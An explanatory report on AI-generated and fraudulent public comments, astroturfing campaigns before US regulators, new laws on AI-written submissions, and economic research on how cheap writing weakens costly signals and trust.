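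The investigation also found half a million fake letters to Congress, according to CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021). Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited gains. The industry had spent $4.2 million on the campaign.

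Most of these fakes were easy to spot because they repeated one another. According to Kreps and Kriner, only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. Some campaigns varied their wording by swapping synonyms, but analysts could still recognise the template. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes one sentence with eight parts and three options for each, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions.

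It is harder to say what the public thought. One analysis that Weiss cites found only about 800,000 comments that were probably both unique and authentic, and by some estimates more than 99% of these opposed the repeal. But the Attorney General's figures leave about four million comments that were not fake. The two counts probably differ because many real people sent form letters. The 99% figure excludes those letters, so it covers only people who wrote their own comments, and their views may differ from those of people who signed someone else's.

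The commission voted 3–2 for repeal in December 2017. Nobody has shown that the fake comments affected the result.

### Tests with machine-written letters

In October 2019, Weiss tested whether a language model could avoid the repetition that exposed those campaigns. Idaho had asked to change its version of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and a federal website was taking comments. Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on older comments and used a program to submit the new ones it generated. The program submitted 1,001 comments in four days, 55.3% of the 1,810 received on the proposal. Some of the generated comments described relevant personal experience. Weiss later withdrew all the generated comments.

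Weiss also asked 108 people, recruited online, to sort some of the machine-written comments from human ones. After practising on easier examples, they were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. Agency staff, who know the subject, might have done better, but GPT-2 was primitive by current standards. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, and by 2021 the main federal comment website, regulations.gov, had a tool to check that commenters were human, though such checks are now cheap to get past.

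Kreps and Kriner ran a larger test in 2020, this time on state legislators. They had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, then had GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, write similar ones. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, four or five to each. Legislators answered 17.3% of the student-written letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023).

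The gap of 1.9 percentage points in reply rates is small but probably not due to chance, given roughly 16,000 emails of each kind. Reply rates were nearly the same on gun control and health, while the machine-written letters did somewhat worse on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. One machine-written letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father, and the legislator who received it wrote back to ask about the name. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind.

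The students in the experiment were not real constituents either. Offices answered about one in six of these letters from outside the district, whether a student or a language model had written them. A reply also does not show that the legislator believed the letter or gave it any weight, since an office may send everyone a standard answer.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) judged that ChatGPT was unlikely to create new problems for public comment, given the safeguards that agencies already had. That is a fair view of the legal position, because an agency that weighs arguments does not need to count comments. But one of those safeguards is software that groups identical comments, so staff can read a form letter once even if 10,000 copies arrive. If a language model words each letter differently and staff spend two minutes on each, 10,000 letters take 333 hours, or more than eight working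 weeks for one person. Agencies could use language models to group letters by argument, which would save much of that time but would not show who sent them.

### The Southern California air district

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against two rules meant to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The district regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. The rules would have set sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising to 90% of heater sales by 2036, and charged manufacturers a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. The district estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

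Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

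Some of the emails looked odd to the district's staff. One thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. The shared address is weak evidence that the emails were fake, because a company might use one address to send emails for many real people.

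Staff then contacted 172 of the people whose names were on the emails. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

Three denials out of five are too few to estimate precisely how many of the 20,000 emails were unauthorised. If the five were a random sample of the senders, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 15% to 95%, or from 3,000 to 19,000 emails. This interval conventionally excludes values that would produce a result at least this extreme, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time. If 15% of the emails were unauthorised, the chance that at least three of five senders would deny writing their emails would be about 2.7%. If 95% were unauthorised, the chance that three or fewer would deny it would be about 2.3%.

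Even that range is too narrow, because the five people who answered were self-selected and the other 167 did not reply. People whose names were used without permission had more reason to reply than people who had sent the email and forgotten about it, so the replies may overstate the problem. They may also understate it, because any invented senders could not have replied. Anywhere from three to 170 of the 172 emails could have been unauthorised. The district said it could not draw a definite conclusion.

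Associations of Californian cities and counties were less careful when they wrote to the state legislature that a consultant had used AI to generate the emails, and that "many" of the people contacted were unaware of them. The word "many" referred to three people. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign but confirms that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. The Times wrote that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, despite the headline on the reprint.

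Clevinger's account also implies that the senders agreed to write. He said the company got the 20,000 messages by contacting more than half a million people from its database of advocates. That response rate of about 4% is nearly twice the 2007 average for direct mail, but it seems plausible for people who had already taken part in campaigns. If he is right, this was an ordinary letter-writing drive by a paid organiser, but if the three people who denied writing are typical, it was large-scale identity fraud, with or without AI. The district's records are consistent with either explanation, or with a mixture of the two.

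Agency insiders told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink, a consultant with an obvious reason to say so, credited them with "turning the tide". The board also faced other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge penalties on gas appliances in court. About 250 people took part in the meeting, many of them worried about costs. With a margin of two votes, the emails or any of these other pressures could have been decisive.

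Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote in spring 2026. The board had sent the rules back to a committee and set no date for another vote.

### Letters from people who did not write them

The evidence from the San Francisco Bay Area is stronger, though the campaign was much smaller. An industry association used Speak4, a platform that advertises its use of AI, to send members of the regional air board emails calling for economic studies of the board's rules. According to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities*, a watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten were sent without the consent of the people named. One of them, Anthony Clewis, said he never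 wrote the letter.

Ten out of 85 is 12%, which is a minimum for that batch because it counts only confirmed cases. The Sierra Club is a party to the dispute because it supports stricter air rules, but the count comes from the newspaper. Neither the count nor Clewis's statement shows that AI wrote the emails. The sender emailed board members directly, so the letters did not appear among the public comments, where the people named might have found them. Advocates have asked the attorney general and three district attorneys to investigate this campaign as well.

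In North Carolina, CiviClick's platform produced emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to what they thought were letters from constituents and learned that these people had not sent them, according to a 2025 report that Takemura cites. The commissioners found out only because they wrote back, and any office could easily do the same with a sample of its mail. In Ohio, regulators have done little about apparently fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

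### When more people really do write

Honest messages can also overwhelm officials. Chen (2026) reports in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles disputes with banks and lenders, had risen fivefold by September 2026. Chen cites the researcher Chris Schmitz, who attributes the rise to ordinary people who now have help with the forms. That is plausible, but Chen doesn't give a starting date or estimate how many complaints people wrote with AI. Companies that file complaints for their customers could also have contributed.

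If Schmitz is right, the old figures were misleading because they left out people who had a grievance but were put off by the paperwork. The new complaints would give the bureau a better picture of how lenders behave. But its staff would have a fifth as much time for each complaint, unless the bureau hired more people or automated some of the work.

The number of comments on federal rules has grown too. Marcum and Paine analysed 19.77 million comments published on regulations.gov. Most federal agencies that take comments online use this site, but the Federal Communications Commission does not.

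| Period | Average number of published comments per year |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | 1,520,000 |

Language models cannot explain most of this growth, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Some of the early increase also reflects agencies moving their records to the site. Marcum and Paine attribute the high totals to a small number of proposals that attract huge organised responses, and find that such proposals have become more common. Language models could add to that trend by making comments easier to write, but a yearly average for 2016 to 2025 cannot show whether they have.

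### The counter that anyone could inflate

Until September 2026, people could fake public interest on regulations.gov much more easily. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its public count of comments received. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal. The count went from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

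Reporters repeated the false counts, writing that 500,000 people had commented on a plan to change the rules for federal grants when the site had published only about 165,000 comments. Even 165,000 is a very large number, so the reporters were right that the plan was unpopular or at least widely noticed. A maintenance order for a single model of Airbus aircraft shows 656,575 comments received and four published. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that somebody inflated that figure, but they can think of no other explanation.

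An agency can have legitimate reasons for publishing fewer comments than it receives. The Environmental Protection Agency often publishes one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, and it published 2,095 of the 121,798 comments it received on a recent water rule. But the loophole let one person misrepresent how many people held a view without inventing identities or writing extra text, so no detector of machine-written text or check for human users would have caught it.

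The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026. It has not corrected the old totals, so anyone comparing a new proposal with an earlier one may still rely on a false figure.

### How new rules treat a person who writes with AI

Suppose a beekeeper tells a chatbot that a pesticide killed 40 hives and asks it to turn this into a letter. The 2021 ACUS recommendation defines a computer-generated comment as one whose "substantive content" software has produced. This letter should not count as one, because the software supplied only the wording. But if the beekeeper asks only for a letter opposing the pesticide and the chatbot supplies the reasons, it probably should. An agency cannot easily tell which kind of letter it has received. ACUS advises agencies to flag computer-generated comments or store them separately where feasible,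 so an honest person's letter could be set aside and never read.

The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from June 2026, uses a similar definition. It would require agencies to check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each comment. The beekeeper would pass with either letter, because the check concerns who sent the comment. But agencies would also have to adopt policies on computer-generated comments, and the bill lets them decide whether to give such comments less consideration. For mass comments, agencies could publish one example and state how many similar ones they had received.

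California has gone further with SB 1159, which its governor signed on September 30, 2026, after it passed every committee and floor vote without opposition (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026). Under the act (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026), AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" for the purposes of seven state laws on public records, meetings, rulemaking and the environment. The act also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted or appeared before a government agency. Like most California laws signed in 2026, it should take effect on January 1, 2027.

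SB 1159 expressly protects people who use AI for their own dealings with an agency, if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The legislature added this clause after a June hearing. In *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the law should separate such uses from fraud, and mentioned people with disabilities who could not otherwise take part.

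The clause still does not define ordinary participation. A reporter comparing police budgets may send the same records request to 400 cities, far more than most people ever send. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed the bill, warned that the bill could deter this kind of research and that an agency could declare a requester to be an AI and ignore the request. Oakland Privacy, the other registered opponent, pointed out that officials would have no clear criteria for telling who had used AI, and might have to question people who are entitled to comment under an alias. Both groups were responding to the version before the June changes, but those changes did not add any criteria.

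The committee doubted that the main provision would do much, since no Californian agency treated AI systems as people. The ban on false representation is more substantial, but it covers only deception that uses AI. A firm that put real people's names on a form letter without their consent, as the marketing firms did in 2017, would not break it. If CiviClick's denial is true, the law would not apply to the campaign that its supporters cited most often, even if all the emails were unauthorised, though other laws against fraud or identity theft might. The ban also sets no penalty of its own.

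SB 1159 also lets agencies use certain tools to check for AI. The committee describes these as tools that AI companies must provide for recognising audio, images and video made by their own systems. They could help a city clerk who suspects that a speaker at an online meeting is a deepfake, but would be little use for an emailed letter. Software that examines text also makes mistakes and could wrongly flag the beekeeper.

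The three measures differ most in how they treat the beekeeper, and none of them covers everything.

| Measure | A real person who wrote with AI | A letter in someone's name without consent | Many similar letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACUS recommendation (2021) | The agency may flag or separate the letter if software supplied the substance | The person named can ask the agency to remove or anonymise it | The agency groups them and reports the total |
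| Federal bill (2026) | Passes the human check, but agency policy could still give the letter less weight | No specific remedy | The agency labels them and can publish one example with the total |
| SB 1159 (2026) | Allowed at an ordinary volume | Banned if the sender knowingly used AI to do it | No rule on how to count them |

ACUS is revisiting the subject. In April 2026 it sought consultants for a project on how agencies process public comments, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026), and in October it asked the public for views. Its 2021 recommendation deliberately did not address how much weight agencies should give the number of comments on each side. If agencies gave the number no weight and made that widely known, organisers would have less reason to inflate it, at least in federal rulemaking. Legislators and elected boards could hardly ignore the number, because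 they have good reason to care how many constituents object.

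## Why cheap writing makes honest messages harder to believe

A councillor who suspects that some letters are fake can believe them all, check each one before acting on it, or ignore them all. An employer with a pile of job applications has the same choice, and so does anyone who gets a message from a stranger. The best choice depends largely on how many of the messages are genuine. A message counts as genuine here if it is what the recipient takes it for, such as a real resident's complaint, even if a language model worded it.

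Let *p* be the share of genuine messages, *B* the gain from acting on a genuine one, *L* the loss from acting on a fake, and *k* the cost of a check that always tells the two apart. On average, accepting a message unchecked yields *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, checking it before deciding yields *pB* − *k*, and ignoring it yields nothing.

As an illustration, suppose that *B* is 1, *L* is 2 and *k* is 0.3, and that 900 people send genuine messages.

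| Fake messages | Share genuine | Accept | Check | Ignore | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | Accept |
| 900 | 50% | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | Check |
| 3,600 | 20% | −1.4 | −0.1 | 0 | Ignore |

The 900 honest people write the same messages in all three cases. With 900 fakes, they still get a response, but only because the recipient checks all 1,800 messages. With 3,600 fakes, none of the honest people gets a response, even though the fakes convince nobody. At two cents a message, those fakes would cost their sender $72.

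The recipient should switch from accepting to checking at about 160 fakes, and from checking to ignoring at 2,100. An easier check would help both the recipient and honest senders. If *k* fell to 0.1, checking would be worthwhile even with 3,600 fakes. If *k* were above two thirds, checking would never be the best choice, and the recipient would switch directly from accepting everything to ignoring everything at 450 fakes. Checks also fail in practice, as when the Southern California air district contacted 172 people about the emails sent in their names and heard back from five.

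For an agency that only wants sound legal arguments, *L* is close to zero, so it can keep accepting letters no matter how many are signed with false names. The model leaves out the time spent reading messages. Including it would make ignoring them attractive sooner.

Recipients have to guess *p*, and they may guess too high. According to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI writing tools are widely used. A recipient who kept accepting everything in the middle case would lose 0.5 per message. So the loss falls on recipients until they become less trusting, and then begins to fall on honest senders.

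### Why effort was informative

The example treats the number of fakes as fixed, but people send more misleading messages when doing so takes less money or effort. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how such costs can make a claim believable. A costly signal is an act that is informative because it is harder or more expensive for those who lack the quality it is meant to show.

Suppose an interview is worth $50 to any applicant. A suitable applicant can write a letter that engages with the details of the job in $10 worth of time, while an unsuitable one would need $80 worth because they would have to learn the subject first. Only suitable applicants will write the letter, so the employer can rely on it even if it contains no verifiable facts. If a language model can write the letter for $1, both kinds of applicant will send it, and the employer can't use it to tell them apart.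 The same would happen if the letter cost everyone $40, since that is still less than the interview is worth.

When writing takes less effort, the writer can even end up worse off. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) shows this with a game about recommendation letters. A professor writes to an employer about a student who is equally likely to be strong or typical, and only the professor knows which. Writing a strong letter takes effort that lowers the professor's payoff by 4, while a weak letter takes none. The professor gains 10 if the employer hires a strong student and 6 if the employer hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one.

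The professor writes strong letters for strong students and is tempted to do the same for typical ones. If the professor always exaggerated for typical students, half of the strong letters would be exaggerated, and the employer would do better to ignore them. If the professor never exaggerated, the employer would act on every strong letter, and exaggerating would then bring a gain of 6 and a loss of 4. The two settle where neither gains by changing course, with the professor exaggerating for half of the typical students and the employer acting on two thirds of the strong letters. Exaggerating then gains the professor 6 × 2/3 = 4 on average, which equals the loss. Two thirds of the strong letters are accurate, so the employer breaks even by acting on them.

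If an AI tool cut the effort of writing a strong letter to 1 and the employer still acted on two thirds of strong letters, the professor would exaggerate for every typical student. The temptation disappears only when the employer acts on one strong letter in six, because the expected gain from exaggerating, 6 × 1/6 = 1, then equals the effort.

| | Strong letter costs 4 | Strong letter costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
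| Typical students who get a strong letter | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the employer acts on a strong letter | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance that a strong student is hired | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance that a typical student is hired | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Professor's expected payoff | 4/3 | 1/3 |

The professor saves 3 on every strong letter, but the professor's payoff still falls to a quarter of what it was. The letters are as accurate as before, but the employer acts on far fewer of them. Since real employers do not decide at random, the one in six can also be read as the share of employers who take such letters seriously. The employer breaks even in both cases, so the whole loss falls on the professor and the students. Refusing to use the tool would not help the professor, because the employer could not tell whether a letter was written with it.

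A higher cost would help, however. With these payoffs, the professor does best when a strong letter costs just over 6, because the professor then never gains by exaggerating for a typical student, and the employer can act on every strong letter. Proposals to charge for sending messages use the same logic. The game also has a second stable outcome, in which the employer ignores all letters and the professor never writes a strong one.

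### What happened to job applications

The most detailed evidence from a real market comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small online jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. According to Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they have little time to work out which applicants are good.

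In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew about 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score how closely proposals engaged with the job description. Before ChatGPT appeared, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $25.67 less, when the average bid was about $150. From March 2024 onward, the same difference in score helped as much as asking for $14.85 less.

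Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals. Workers took about a minute and a half, on average, to read a job post and apply. Those who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, when hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After language models spread, a tailored proposal no longer predicted a good result. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool scored more than twice as high for tailoring as the average proposal before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

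The average number of applications per job also rose, from 29 to 63, and each application's chance of success fell by more than half. Galdin and Silbert do not show how much of that increase was due to AI. Whatever the cause, it is harder for an employer to choose among twice as many applications with a less useful way to sort them.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, then removed the written proposals from the model to isolate the effect of losing the signal. Employers then hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower pay more than made up for weaker hires. Able workers did worse partly because they tended to have higher costs, so they could not win by underbidding everyone else.

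That simulation assumes proposals are completely uninformative. Real employers were still paying more for tailored proposals in 2024, so the actual effect by then was probably smaller.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what employers on the same website did when it released its AI writing tool to some paying members in April 2023. They analysed 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months, and measured tailoring by the keywords a letter shared with the job post. After the release, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52%. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, strengthened by 22%.

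Employers could not see who had used the tool, and they also gave less weight to tailoring in letters written without it. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for those letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. This is the closest the evidence comes to the case of the 900 honest senders whom the recipient stops answering. But the researchers could not observe ChatGPT use, so the 36% figure may include letters from people who used ChatGPT instead of the website's tool.

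The link weakened by about half among employers who had hired on the website shortly before the release, and by a little over a quarter among the others. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers knew what applications used to look like and noticed the change. If so, people who rarely deal with strangers' messages may be slower to become suspicious.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled, the share that workers completed, or wages. The finding on jobs filled conflicts little with the simulation, where that share fell by only 1.5% even with no signal at all. Employers can fill just as many jobs while choosing worse applicants. The two studies disagree about pay, but Cui and colleagues followed the market for only five months after the release, when letters still carried some information.

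### When cheaper writing helps the reader

Some people have something useful to say but write it badly. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with 480,948 people who signed up to an online job market in the summer of 2021. Half of them got software that pointed out errors and suggested clearer wording while they wrote their profiles. The software was not a generative model and did not write the profiles. The weakest writers improved most, and people with the software were 8% more likely to be hired.

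Employers' average satisfaction with the workers they hired was 8.8 out of 10 in both groups. If correct writing had been a sign of ability, the software would have disguised weaker workers, and employers would have been disappointed with some of their hires. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that good writing mostly helped employers see what a worker could do. The experiment does not show whether the additional hires came at the expense of other applicants.

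This result can be reconciled with the later findings. Galdin and Silbert found that employers paid a premium for tailoring, but the study detected none for general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. A spelling checker therefore removes distracting errors while hiding little that employers relied on, but when a tool tailors the letter, the tailoring is no longer evidence that the applicant read the job description.

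ChatGPT can make a writer's expertise easier or harder to judge, depending on who uses it. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) recruited 343 people for *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* to write pitches for a job or a start-up, in a field they knew and in one they did not. Participants wrote each pitch without ChatGPT and could then use it to improve the text. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. Their errors were 4% to 9% larger when the writers had access to ChatGPT.

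For writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, the estimates became more accurate. ChatGPT helped the experts more than the non-experts, perhaps because the experts knew the technical terms in English and could direct it better. Suppose a tool raises an expert's pitch from 6 out of 10 to 9, but a non-expert's only from 5 to 6. The expert becomes easier to spot, whereas raising both pitches to 9 would hide the difference. The pitches date from 2023, and newer models may supply the technical terms that only experts knew then. The evaluators were also told whether a writer had access to ChatGPT, which most real readers don't know.

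In *How will Generative AI impact Communication?*, Gans (2024) considers readers who have limited attention and find clear messages easier to read. Suppose three messages in ten are worth $1 each to the reader and the rest are worth nothing. Reading a muddled message takes 50 cents' worth of attention, and a clear one takes 20 cents' worth. The sender gains $10 if the reader reads a useful message and $4 if the reader reads a useless one.

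| Cost of writing clearly | Who writes clearly | What the reader does | Reader's gain per message received |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | Nobody | Reads nothing | 0 |
| $6 | Only senders with useful messages | Reads the clear messages | 24 cents |
| $1 | Everyone | Reads everything | 10 cents |

In this invented example, the first fall in cost helps the reader a great deal, because clear writing is easier to read and suggests that the message is useful. After the second fall, clear writing is still easier to read but no longer suggests that the message is useful. The reader is still better off than when clear writing cost $12, and the senders gain from each fall.

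Gans also models a case in which effort only shows that the sender cares about the message. A handwritten condolence note is close to this case, since people don't read it for information. In this model, AI makes real effort harder to recognise, less communication gets through, and neither side benefits.

Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing to inform from writing to persuade. A tenant who reports damp wants the housing officer to know which wall is wet, and a clearer letter helps them both. A job applicant wants the job even if another applicant would do it better. Most letters do some of each. The tenant, for example, may also want to exaggerate the damp.

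Language models tend to help inform readers when writers have useful facts but struggle to put them into words. They tend to mislead when readers treat effort as evidence and people with nothing to back up their message benefit from the tool at least as much as everyone else. Astroturfing is an extreme example, because the operator of a campaign can use a model to create a thousand apparent supporters, while a real supporter only uses it to improve one letter.

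### Doing more to stand out

Honest senders can try to stay ahead of imitators by doing more work. In the earlier example, an interview is worth $50. If each page of job-specific work costs a suitable applicant $2 and an unsuitable one $10, five pages are enough to set the suitable applicant apart, because they cost that applicant $10 but would cost an unsuitable one the full $50.

Suppose AI cuts the cost per page to $1 for the suitable applicant and $2 for the unsuitable one. Keeping imitators out now takes 25 pages, so the suitable applicant spends $25, more than twice as much as before, and the employer has five times as much to read. The total rises because AI cuts the unsuitable applicant's cost per page by a larger proportion. If both costs had halved, the suitable applicant would have needed ten pages and still spent $10.

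Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, reaches the same conclusion in a much fuller model. Society can end up worse off even if readers can still tell strong applicants from weak ones, because the additional work outweighs the savings. AI companies may have an incentive to make this worse, because improving their tools for weaker applicants forces stronger ones to produce more and so buy more assistance.

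In Vaccari's model, applicants can also provide evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work trial. This helps strong applicants stand out without writing longer letters. But more capacity for such trials does not always make readers better informed, because the AI company may respond by changing its product and prices to serve weaker applicants instead.

Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, study people early in their careers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. In their main case, employers can still tell who is able. Less able people buy output and work less, while the most able buy none and, unless AI is very cheap, work harder than before to stay ahead. If the work has no value except as a signal, as with an exam answer, no worker gains from AI and many lose. If the work is useful in itself, cheap enough AI can leave everyone better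 off. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) likewise predicts that AI can raise routine research output while making it a weaker sign of talent.

A cover letter is similar to the exam answer because nobody needs it once the job is filled. A comment that points out an error in an agency's cost estimate is more like useful output, because it can improve the rule no matter who or what wrote the comment. These results are theoretical, and neither Vaccari nor Cetemen and Ozdenoren measure the size of the effects.

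### Who loses when readers rely on reputation

When readers can no longer judge a message by the effort behind it, they can judge the sender instead. The employers on Freelancer.com did this by giving more weight to past work. The evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment were 6% to 9% more interested in costlier evidence, such as background checks, when writers could use ChatGPT. Some institutions have gone further and closed channels that used to be open to anyone.

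Judging people by their record is sensible for each reader, but it is hard on those who don't have one yet. A talented newcomer to Freelancer.com could once win a first job with a tailored proposal, and that job would bring a first review. If employers look mainly at reviews, the newcomer may never get one. Workers who had never been hired on the site sent 21% of applications in the period after ChatGPT's release, up from 13%.

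Reputation is also a poor substitute for what employers used to learn from proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals had helped to reveal. An employer who relies on these characteristics will often pass over a better worker for one who has been on the platform longer. Cui and colleagues expect worse effects for first-time jobseekers and college applicants, who have fewer other ways to show what they can do.

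This could hurt some of the people whom writing tools help most. An immigrant with good skills and poor English can now send a fluent letter, but it will do little good if employers have stopped reading letters from strangers. An MP's office that stopped trusting emails from strangers would still take calls from party members, local firms and established charities, but the tenant with the damp flat would find it harder to get through, even with a better letter than before.

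As readers rely more on reputation, people gain more by faking it. A fraudster can buy an established account in an afternoon, while an honest newcomer may need months or years to build the same history.

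## Whether trust has fallen, and what people and institutions now do

If easily produced writing has the effect the economic models predict, people should now be less willing to believe messages from strangers. Researchers can ask people how much they trust what they read, test whether they can tell genuine messages from fakes, or watch what they do. These methods can give different results, because someone who tells a pollster that the internet is full of bots may still believe the next friendly message they get.

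A fall in trust can help people, as when shoppers stop believing fake reviews. It does harm when people reject genuine messages without getting any better at spotting fakes.

### What people tell pollsters

In August 2025, nine in ten American adults told the Pew Research Center that they at least sometimes come across news they think is inaccurate, and about half (51%) said they generally find it difficult to tell what is true. Such reports were already common before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In 2019, 89% of Americans said they encountered made-up news at least sometimes, according to a survey cited in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). The 2019 and 2025 figures do not form a proper trend, because "made-up" is a stronger word than "inaccurate". Even with identical wording, a figure already close to 90% could not have risen much.

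Both questions were about news. A person can distrust journalists and still believe a stranger's review of a toaster.

In a 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 40% said that AI will harm society, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). That does not show whether they believe the emails they get, since some of them may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

Other factors were also weakening trust before language models could write well. Politicians in at least a dozen countries had adopted Donald Trump's accusation of "fake news" by 2017, and Schiff and colleagues describe how hostility between parties leads people to dismiss damaging reports about their own side. Anyone who finds that trust is lower now than ten years ago would have to separate the effects of these factors from those of AI.

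Many people doubt that they can recognise AI-generated content. In a CNET survey of American social media users, 44% were confident that they could tell real content from content that AI had made or altered (O'Rourke, 2026, *Can You Identify AI Content?*). Most said they check images and videos in some way, usually by looking for visual flaws such as distorted hands, but only 25% search for the same image elsewhere, and another 25% do nothing. The American Press Institute found that 36% of those aged 13 to 17 think they can distinguish AI-generated from human content very or extremely well, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over.

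### Whether people can recognise machine-written text

People's confidence that they can recognize machine-written text is a poor guide, because most do little better than guess. In the best-known tests, six experiments that Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023, 4,600 participants judged whether a person or a machine had written a self-description. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). They did poorly partly because they looked for the wrong signs. For example, they took personal pronouns as evidence of a human author, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026), but language models can easily use them too. A model that imitates such signs can produce text that readers find more human than text by real people.

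Newer tests with professionals have had similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews one in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell expert answers to newspaper readers' mental health questions from machine-written ones. In another test, 63 university lecturers judged excerpts in the style of German academic writing. They recognised 57% of the machine-written texts and 64% of the human ones, slightly better than chance.

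Lecturers' judgments would be a dangerous basis for accusing students of using a model. Suppose lecturers flag 57% of model-written essays and 36% of student-written ones. If a model wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, they would flag 57 of those and 324 of the 900 written by students, so about 85% of the accusations would be false. Lecturers would presumably accuse only when they felt sure, which would reduce the number of false accusations but not necessarily their share.

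People who use language models for writing every day do much better. They can identify machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy and point to the features that gave it away. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines Amazon reviews by people who suspect a book is machine-written, and leaves open whether they have recognised real signs of machine writing or are guessing. Both are plausible, and an author who gets such a review cannot easily find out which is true.

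Readers may also find it easier to detect AI from an account's behavior over time than from a single text. In the week-long texting trial, though, most volunteers identified the AI agent only after learning that one of their two partners was a machine.

### What suspicion does to honest senders

In a 2021 experiment, Köbis and Mossink warned participants that a machine may have written what they were reading. The warning made participants trust the content less but did not make them significantly better at recognising machine-written text, according to *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026).

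Suppose a reader gets 100 messages, ten of them fake, and such a warning makes the reader ten percentage points less likely to believe each one. On average, the reader will reject one more fake message and nine more genuine ones. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fake does. It may well be worthwhile for requests to transfer savings, but it probably isn't for letters about damp flats. A warning that helps people tell fake messages from genuine ones would not have this drawback.

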